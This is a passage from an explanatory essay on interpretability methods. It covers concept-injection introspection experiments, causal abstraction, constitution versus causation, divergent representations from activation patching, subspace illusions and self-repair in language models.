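The explanation was a document about how transformers give later tokens access to earlier activations, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With an injection, adding the explanation raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, it raised the probability of a false "yes" by only 0.6 percentage points. The difference along each row is the effect of the injection itself, which was 0.1 points without the explanation and 39.1 points with it.

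An injection could make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. On factual questions with clear answers, it shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the answer to the question about injection. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection raised that probability by up to 25.8 points. Some of the main effect may therefore come from the model being unsure.

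The document's effect also varies between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy at telling injections from non-injections was 75% without the document and 38% with it. In the original model, a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% accuracy without the document. The 39.9% detection rate therefore applies only to one model with one prompt.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured how much its choice revealed in bits, where identifying the concept perfectly every time would give

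$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$$

The model's choice carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept without the document and 1.05 with it, so something specific to the concept must have lasted until the question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that an effect can last without the model recognising it. A leftover trace of "death" could make the model choose "death" from a list even if nothing in the model represents that the concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

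Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming its content are separate. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. When they stopped injecting before the model started its reply, it reported an injection about as often as when they continued. But it mentioned the right concept far less often, at least when they had injected it in the middle or upper layers. When the model named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time. The model seems to have detected something unusual and then guessed the concept.

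When the steered model says "yes", it isn't always reporting an injection. At one layer and strength where detection was good, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

Back-patching creates a path from a higher layer to a lower one that no ordinary pass contains. In the detection experiments, by contrast, the path from earlier activations to later answers is open in every conversation, and the researcher supplies only the unusual content. These experiments therefore support a stronger claim about the unedited model, that its answers to such questions can depend on its earlier activations as well as on the words. It is less clear whether a model uses that path to monitor itself in ordinary conversation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh, Linzen and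 Ravfogel, who found that models reporting injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the text. Such a model may be detecting that something in the conversation is out of place, whether the change was made to the activations or to the text.

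## Are features and algorithms causes, or descriptions of the activations that carry them?

A feature in a neural network is usually a direction in activation space, so its value is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer at one token position. In the earlier example with two coordinates, (4, 1), the feature was their sum, 5. The sum is 5 as soon as the coordinates are 4 and 1, without a separate step to compute it. We therefore can't use time or the order of dependence to determine whether the coordinates act on the feature or the feature acts on them.

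### Parts and wholes

Constitution is the non-causal relation between a whole, or a higher-level property, and the parts or states that make it up at the same time. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) contrasts it with causation. A whole and its parts overlap in space and time and depend on each other, whereas a cause and its effect don't overlap, and the effect depends on the cause but not the reverse.

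In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for constitution called mutual manipulability. A part's activity is relevant to what the whole does if intervening on the part changes the whole and intervening on the whole changes the part. Craver modelled the test on neuroscience, where bottom-up experiments stimulate or inhibit a part of the brain, and top-down experiments give someone a task and measure what the part does. Blood flow in the brain rises during mental tasks, but preventing the rise wouldn't stop a person from doing them. Blood flow therefore fails the bottom-up half of the test, and Craver excludes it from the mechanism.

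The two coordinates pass both halves of the test. Raising only the first coordinate from 4 to 6 raises the sum from 5 to 7. The earlier patch changed both coordinates, to (6, 3), and raised the sum to 9. A third coordinate in the same layer would fail the test, because the sum doesn't include it.

### Fat-handed interventions

Craver required both kinds of experiment to be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. An edit to the feature could then affect a coordinate only through the feature, as M2 requires. But changing the sum requires changing at least one coordinate, so an intervention on the whole is also an intervention on its parts. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. The hook in this example sets the sum to 9 only by writing the coordinates, 6 and 3, to memory.

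Baumgartner and Casini argue that anything that changes both a whole and one of its parts has a separate causal path to each, because the whole and the part are distinct. By this argument, every cause of the feature is a common cause of the feature and at least one coordinate, so it cannot be an ideal intervention on the feature with respect to its coordinates. Woodward rejects the term "common cause" here because he thinks the effects of a common cause must be independently fixable, and a whole and its parts aren't. Baumgartner and Casini reply that their argument requires only the two paths.

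The argument assumes that the whole can't be reduced to its parts. This is less plausible for a feature than for a process in the brain, since the sum is by definition the two coordinates added together. If the feature is the same state under another description, there is only one path, but then the top-down experiment doesn't show one thing acting on another either.

Applying the same reasoning to features, by counting the coordinates as a route that bypasses the feature, would be too strict. Setting the sum to 9 changes the coordinates, and the coordinates affect the output, so by that standard no edit could ever show that the feature affects the output. It would also be impossible to show that a gas's temperature affects its pressure, since heating a gas changes how its molecules move.

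Setting the sum of two coordinates has a definite effect only if the output doesn't depend on which coordinates make up the sum. Suppose a later layer computes twice the sum. The pairs (6, 3), (9, 0) and (2, 7) then all give 18, so setting the sum to 9 has a definite effect. If the later layer instead subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the same pairs give 3, 9 and −5. Setting the sum to 9 then has no single effect, and a researcher who reports one is reporting the effect of a particular pair.

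When the effect is definite, the feature can be a better cause to cite than the coordinates. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if any pair that sums to 9 gives 18, it is misleading to cite (6, 3) in particular as the cause.

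### Craver's revision and its critics

In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich proposed a new account that avoids interventions on wholes. They describe a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and its constituents as whatever lies causally between the two. They consider the following evidence sufficient to show that a part is a constituent:

- Blocking the part while providing the input changes or prevents the output.
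- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- When the input leads to the output, the part is active.
- The activity that the experimenter blocks or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity seen when the input leads to the output, and the amounts overlap.

Researchers already do much of this when they ablate a feature, steer with it, and record its value on ordinary prompts. But the last condition is stricter than common practice. For example, steering with a vector many times larger than a typical natural change would probably fail it.

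Baumgartner and Casini object that this account turns constitution into ordinary causation. Tapping a worm on the head makes it move, but changing the relation between taps and movement would require rewiring its brain. In a language model, tapping corresponds to changing the prompt, and rewiring corresponds to changing the weights. The revised experiments change only the input and the parts, so they never manipulate the phenomenon itself. They also leave open the original question of how a feature is related to its coordinates, both of which lie between the prompt and the output.

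Another objection is that a part can fail the conditions and still be a constituent. Craver and his co-authors count both of a person's kidneys as constituents, but either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one has no effect. Attention heads that back each other up would fail the conditions for the same reason. The account therefore can't separate constituents from other parts, which Craver's original test was meant to do.

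Passing the conditions may not be enough either, if "causally between" means that influence actually passes from the input through the part to the output. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system where it never does, because the part behaves differently in three contexts:

| Context | Does the input affect the part? | Does the part affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
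| 1 | No, the part is active anyway | Yes | Blocking |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating |
| 3 | Yes | No | Recording |

A researcher could make this mistake by ablating a feature on one set of prompts, steering with it on another and recording it on a third. Using the same prompts throughout would help. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a more direct check, blocking the other routes to see whether changing the input still changes the output. In a network, patching can block those routes by holding their activations at the values they would have had without the change.

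Their own theory uses the fat-handed problem to define constitution. A part is a constituent if it belongs to a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the whole, including any not yet discovered, also changes at least one member of the set. For the sum, this set is the two coordinates. The first coordinate alone isn't enough, because a cause can raise the sum by changing only the second, and a third coordinate would be redundant.

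In neuroscience, the claim that certain parts make up a whole is supported by a long, unsuccessful search for something that changes the whole without changing the parts. For a feature, arithmetic is enough to show that it can't change unless the activations do. The same is true of every direction in activation space, including random ones that make no difference to the output. Researchers can use the theory to identify what makes up a feature, but they still need experiments to find out whether the feature affects anything.

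### Two models and two maps

Causal abstraction relates the two levels without saying that either acts on the other. Let $L$ be a causal model of the network and $H$ a causal model of a simpler algorithm. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the pair an exact transformation if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

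$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, we edit the network, run it and translate the result, while on the right, we translate the edit and run the algorithm. Both must end in the same state. Each state of the algorithm, and each intervention under consideration, must have a counterpart in the network, but the maps needn't cover every state of the network or every possible edit.

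A constructive abstraction is a stricter version. Each variable in the algorithm has its own group of activations, the groups don't overlap, and a separate function computes each variable's value from its group. Some activations may belong to no group.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a same-or-different task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. A simple circuit for the task has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3 = A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$. Otherwise, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ are each 0.

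They also describe a small neural network that implements the circuit. Its first layer has four units:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \quad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \quad \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4) \quad \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

where ReLU changes negative numbers to 0. Let $p$ be the sum of the first two units and $q$ the sum of the last two. The remaining layers compute

$$y = \text{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q)$$

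In the translation, $B_1$ is 1 if the first two units are equal, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two are equal, and $C$ is 1 if $y$ is 0. The second layer of units has no counterpart in the circuit.

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first layer is 1, 0, 0, 0, which translates to $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$. The output is $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so $C = 0$, as in the circuit. If we patch the first two units with the values 0 and 0 from a run whose first pair matches, then $y = 0$ and $C = 1$. Setting $B_1$ to 1 in the circuit also gives $C = 1$.

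The network and the circuit don't agree for every edit. Setting the first two units to 1 and 1 makes them equal, which seems to mean $B_1 = 1$, and the circuit then gives $C = 1$. In the network, however, $p$ is now 2, so $y = 2 - 1.98 = 0.02$ and $C = 0$. No input produces two 1s here, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues limit constructive abstraction to values that arise from the network's inputs, so this mismatch doesn't rule out the circuit as a constructive abstraction of the network.

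An abstraction can also leave out all the intermediate steps. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a set of input-output pairs as a causal model with two nodes, and this model is an abstraction of any network that produces those pairs. A successful abstraction therefore provides information about a network's internal steps only to the extent that it includes intermediate steps.

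### A circuit that needs two changes

Geiger and colleagues give a second circuit for the same task. Like $B_1$, $D_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$. But $D_2$ depends directly on all four inputs and is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The output $C$ copies $D_2$, and nothing depends on $D_1$.

This circuit can be translated into the first one by reading $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise. The translation loses no information, since anyone can recover $D_2$ from $B_1$ and $B_2$. The table shows some edits for the input 1, 0, 1, 1:

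| Edit to the second circuit | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $C$ | Translated $B_1$ | Translated $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $D_1$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set $D_1$ to 1 and replace the equation for $D_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $D_1$ to 1 doesn't change the output, and under the translation it changes both $B_1$ and $B_2$. To change $B_1$ alone, we also have to replace the equation for $D_2$ with one that gives 1 if $A_3 = A_4$. The output then changes to 1, as it does when we set $B_1$ to 1 in the first circuit.

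So $B_1$ is a cause of $C$ in the first circuit, although $D_1$, which always has the same value as $B_1$, has no effect on $C$ in the second. The double edit affects $C$ only through $D_2$. This resembles a fat-handed intervention, because changing one high-level variable requires changing two lower-level mechanisms. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ were activations in the same layer, a single hook could translate them into $B_1$ and $B_2$, change $B_1$ and translate back, so the edit might look ordinary in practice.

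Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the second circuit doesn't really implement the first. They are still inclined to say it does, because the translation correctly predicts the result of every matching edit. They attribute the intuition to our standards for good explanations.

### Must the algorithm keep the network's order?

The definition in *Causal Abstraction* requires $\omega$ to preserve an order among interventions. For example, setting both $h_1$ and $h_2$ includes setting $h_1$ alone, so the translation of the larger intervention must include the translation of the smaller one. The definition doesn't require variables in the algorithm to follow the network's dependence order. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction generally creates cycles, even when the original model has none, as in the bubble sort example.

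Under constructive abstraction, if $B_1$ affects $C$ in the algorithm, then editing the activations for $B_1$ must still be able to change the activations for $C$, so the network must contain a path from the first group to the second. This is no longer guaranteed once we allow translations, since the second circuit has no path from $D_1$ to $C$.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that preserves the order of layers. Each layer has its own reversible map, so a translated variable can't mix activations from different layers. The second circuit also satisfies this requirement, because $D_1$ and $D_2$ can share a layer that comes before $C$.

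Even when the order of layers is fixed, it can leave open which quantity comes first. Recall the program $h_1 = 2x$, $h_2 = h_1 + 3$, and compare two algorithms:

$$r = 2x, \quad s = r + 3 \qquad\qquad s = 2x + 3, \quad r = s - 3$$

In the algorithm on the left, $s$ depends on $r$. In the one on the right, $r$ depends on $s$. The program implements the left one if we read $r$ from $h_1$ and $s$ from $h_2$. It also implements the right one if we read $s$ as $h_1 + 3$ and $r$ as $h_2 - 3$. For an input of 1:

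| Edit | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Left reading | Right reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | $r = 2$, $s = 5$ | $s = 5$, $r = 2$ |
| Set $h_1$ to 6 | 6 | 9 | $r$ set to 6, $s$ becomes 9 | $s$ set to 9, $r$ becomes 6 |
| Set $h_2$ to 9 | 2 | 9 | $s$ set to 9, $r$ stays 2 | $r$ set to 6, $s$ stays 5 |

Both algorithms predict every result correctly. We could tell the forward and reversed programs apart earlier by editing activations only because we already knew which activation carried which quantity. The edits do show that $h_1$ affects $h_2$, but whether $r$ affects $s$ depends on how we interpret the activations, and the order of the layers doesn't determine the interpretation.

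### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. If the maps can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite or countably infinite, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
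- The algorithm fits into the network, with a separate neuron for each variable, an order that respects the algorithm's dependences and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The proof, in the appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, uses a map that makes each coordinate of a translated layer identify the layer's complete state. In the same-or-different task, for example, we can write the input 1, 0, 1, 1 as the number 1011. Suppose a translated layer has a coordinate for $B_1$, a coordinate for $B_2$ and a spare. In an unedited run, all three contain 1011. We read $B_1$ by comparing the first two digits of its coordinate, and $B_2$ by comparing the last two digits of its own.

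If we now patch the coordinate for $B_1$ with 1111 from another run, the layer contains 1111, 1011 and 1011. The coordinates are always identical in unedited runs, so the map can send this combination back to almost any activation vector we choose. We choose one that makes the network output 1, because the algorithm outputs 1 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. The network then passes the test, but only because we had already worked out the answer when we built the map. For a different algorithm, we would choose different vectors.

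The maps in this proof respect the order of layers, so requiring an algorithm to keep the network's dependence order doesn't prevent the result.

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see how easily this happens in practice. They measured accuracy as the share of patches after which the network gave the output that the algorithm predicted. In a small network trained on the same-or-different task, linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones for two of the algorithms tested. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer, so where the network appeared to keep these variables depended on the kind of map used. With a non-linear map, accuracy was above 80% even in a network with random weights.

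They then tested language models of four sizes, with up to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Non-linear maps matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

A third algorithm for the same-or-different task never scored much above 50% with any map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived the maps are, but only this one of the three algorithms posed that difficulty.

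### Linear maps

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that very simple objects implement very complicated computations if we can map physical states to computational states however we like. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among an object's parts must also match those in the computation. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if we can choose the parts however we like.

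The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of a layer's coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the same-or-different task, no grouping of individual neurons matched the simple circuit, but a rotation revealed it. In the 410-million-parameter language model, an eight-layer non-linear map worked both before training began and at every stage afterward. A linear map came close to perfect only after full training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, which suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned.

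Sun and Toneva also use linear maps, to test whether two networks share an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether activations from the two networks are as similar as activations from variants of the same network. A score near 1 means they can't tell the networks apart. On the task with Juana and Kristi, the average score was 0.73 between GPT-2 models, 0.92 between Pythia models, and 0.13 between models from different families. Earlier work had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits, so the linear comparison can distinguish algorithms at least in this case.

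But the definition of causation gives no reason to prefer linear maps. Researchers usually use them because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences are an exception, since they sometimes store a symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that carries a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction to linear maps is a reasonable working assumption. However, some linear maps scored higher in Sutter and colleagues' tests than the network scored on the task, so a linear map can still contribute answers that the network doesn't produce. The restriction also doesn't settle which of the two readings of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is right, because the functions that read a variable's value from its coordinates can still add or subtract 3.

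### New cases

A map that stores answers should fail on cases its builder didn't anticipate. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy was low. Their other maps did well, but they tested those on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. The test cases therefore need to differ from the training cases in a relevant way.

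Geiger and colleagues see this as the difference between implementing an algorithm and having an algorithm that explains behaviour. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces with the simple circuit, we would expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find variables inside language models and then predicted how the models would handle changed versions of a task. In one task, a model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the changed version replaced Canadian dollars with Turkish lira.

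This standard can favour an algorithm that fits the network less exactly. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception written into it would fit the network perfectly. But under that algorithm, we couldn't say that the network had misrepresented the pair as matching, because its variable would take the value the algorithm specifies. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, perhaps because it predicts more about new inputs.

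### Permitted interventions

We could also limit which edits count. The theorem already allows only values from runs of the network, including runs with earlier patches. In the example with 1111 and 1011, each number came from an ordinary run, and only the combination was new.

We could also exclude new combinations, but that would remove much of the reason for editing. For example, we could not set $h_2$ to 9 while $h_1$ is 2.

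Requiring edits to be modular, as hard interventions are, doesn't rule out contrived translations either. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that edits defined by any reversible translation meet this requirement.

A more promising limit would allow only edits to variables that the network's later steps respond to consistently. The sum of two coordinates qualifies if the next layer gives 18 for every pair that adds to 9. The contrived map for the same-or-different task fails this test because the next layer never compares digits, and the output after a patch depends on which activation vector the map's builder chose. This limit would also allow both readings of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which describe the same two activations and predict the same result for every edit.

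## Does an edited network tell us how the unedited network works?

Setting $h_2$ to 9 when the input is 1 leaves $h_1$ at 2. No input to the small network produces this combination, because $h_2$ is 3 more than $h_1$ in every unedited run. Edits often produce combinations like this because they leave everything upstream unchanged. A divergent representation is an edited internal state unlike any the unedited network reaches on ordinary inputs.

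Backtracking would avoid the unnatural state but, as before, reveal nothing about what $h_2$ contributes. So the unnatural state is useful here, though it can also mislead. Suppose the last step of the network contained one more neuron:

$$y = 10 - h_2 + h_1 + 5\,\text{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1 - 3)$$

In every unedited run, $h_2 - h_1 - 3$ is 0, so the extra neuron contributes nothing and the output is still 7. Setting $h_2$ to 9 activates the neuron and gives 10 − 9 + 2 + 20 = 23. The same patch lowered the original network's output from 7 to 3. A researcher who saw only the rise to 23 would conclude that the network uses $h_2$ to raise its output, but in unedited runs $h_2$ only lowers it.

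### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping some of a vector's coordinates and keeping the rest will nearly always produce divergent states, given enough swaps. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 5 centred on zero. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both on its edge, but patching the first coordinate of (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc, about 7.1 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

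They then measured divergence in language models for three kinds of edit:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations, as many steering methods do.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with an approximation that it assembles from a small number of learned features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a linear map to find a subspace where patches give the outputs that a hypothesis predicts.

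Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other in a baseline comparison. This was true even of edits that reliably had the intended effect on the output.

Some divergence is harmless. In the example with two coordinates, patching (4, 1) to (6, 3) adds 2 to both, which doesn't change the output of a later layer that only subtracts one from the other. The added vector lies in that layer's null space, the set of changes that don't affect its output. The patch would still matter for a claim about how much each coordinate contributes separately.

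Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of three units that recognises class A. It adds up the units and chooses A if the score is above 0. The third unit computes ReLU$(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$. The average difference between the A and B examples below is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows add it to the B examples:

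| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but one works only through unit 3, which no natural example activates. Such a pathway can go unnoticed until the context changes. In a version of this network with a third class, C, the same edit produces A in some contexts and C in others, including contexts where the unedited network would not output C.

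Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. It pulls each edited vector towards an average of natural vectors that already have the values the edit is supposed to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. Maps with less divergence also tended to work better on classes outside their training data.

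They acknowledge that the penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also measures divergence only at the edited layer. In the small network, it would not penalize setting $h_2$ to 9, because 9 is an ordinary value of $h_2$ when the input is 3, even though its combination with $h_1 = 2$ is unnatural.

### The subspace patching illusion

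Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already shown how a patch can work through a pathway that the network doesn't use. Take a network with three hidden units that copies its input:

$$u_1 = x \qquad u_2 = 0 \qquad u_3 = x \qquad y = 2u_2 + u_3$$

Only $u_3$ carries the input to the output. The unit $u_1$ varies with the input but is causally disconnected, since nothing reads it. The unit $u_2$ is dormant: the output would respond to it, but it is always 0. Now patch the sum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, keeping their difference:

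| Run | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 5$, no edit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $x = 1$, no edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x = 1$, both units patched in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x = 1$, only their sum patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last patch, $u_1$ supplies the variation and $u_2$ supplies the effect, but the two are unrelated in an unedited run. Their sum appears to carry the input only because the patch gives exactly the output for an input of 5.

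Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the example with Juana and Kristi, which the model has to complete with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had shown that the model uses the position of the repeated name to choose the other one. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction that carries this position inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after it. They then patched along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

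| Place | Direction from DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues got a similar result for 40 pairs of facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They expect the illusion to be common because an MLP's hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so many directions in it don't affect the MLP's output. In GPT-2 Small, they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend patching the residual stream, since all the computation at that depth has to pass through it.

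In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. In the copying network, patching $u_3$ alone is the right edit, and it raises the output from 1 to 5. But after Wu and colleagues remove the part of $u_3$ that the output ignores, the patch raises the output only to 1.8. The misleading direction, treated the same way, raises it to 2.6, so the right direction looks worse by this test. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length one, both give 5, so the test still doesn't distinguish them.

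Their criticism doesn't affect the comparison with a full patch. If a component carried the position of the name, replacing its full activation with the one from the other sentence should have moved the output in the same direction as the partial patch. Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect on the logits large for a single component.

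### Detecting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit becomes active only when its input exceeds the highest value it has on any test prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts don't change. They ran about 1.4 million edits with the pathways switched on and off. If an edit gives the intended answer only with the pathways on, it has succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

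In Liu and Chen's tests, an edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor indicator of whether the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 when the task was to choose "he" or "she", and never above 0.62 on any task. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. This can happen in the small network with the extra neuron, where raising $h_2$ by only 0.1 activates the neuron and raises the output from 7 to 7.4, while lowering $h_2$ by 4 leaves it inactive.

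This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, flags patched activations that are unusually far from natural ones, relative to how much natural activations vary. It classifies a flagged activation as harmful if the patch changes the result by at least 10% of the original difference. But researchers also hope to see a large effect from a genuine patch, so the size of the effect doesn't show which pathway produced it.

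Liu and Chen's alternative is to rerun the edited network while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer, then measure how much of the edit's effect disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refinement that also checks combinations helped in some models but not others.

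Training an edit to succeed makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task in models with the more visible kind of pathway, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%.

The problem seems less common in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons with activations outside their usual range. The exception came when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions in Qwen2.5-7B most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of successful edits to the model's choice between "is" and "are" then depended on such neurons. These figures may be too low because their check can miss unnatural combinations of activations.

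### Later layers that compensate

Later layers of a network can also respond to an edit in a way that hides what the edited component normally does. McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's output changes the answer's logit when all other layers keep their unedited values. The total effect is how much the logit changes after the layer is ablated and later layers have processed the new value. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation should also disrupt later layers.

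Ablating attention in layer 18, for example, made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. In the middle layers, this response and the weaker erasure by late MLPs together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that normally adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Earlier researchers had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can compensate for the loss.

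Their toy model of self-repair has an input $u$, a component $x = u$ and a backup $f$:

$$y = x + f \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For an input of 5, $x$ is 5, the backup is 0 and the output is 5, all of it supplied by $x$. If we ablate $x$ to 0, the backup rises to 5 and the output doesn't change. To measure what $x$ contributed in the unedited run, we have to ablate $x$ while holding the backup at 0, which lowers the output to 0. But the unedited network never has both $x$ and the backup at 0 for an input of 5, so a rule against divergent states would exclude the edit that gives the right answer about the unedited run.

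### Causes that single edits miss

Single edits to a network can miss redundant causes. Aaron Mueller explains why in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one throw at a time suggests that neither of them broke it.

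Suppose two neurons, $a_1$ and $a_2$, feed a third that can't exceed 10:

$$b = \min(a_1 + a_2,\ 10)$$

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 9, then $b$ is 10. Ablating either neuron alone lowers $b$ to 9, and ablating both lowers it to 0. The drops from ablating each neuron alone add up to only 2 of the 10.

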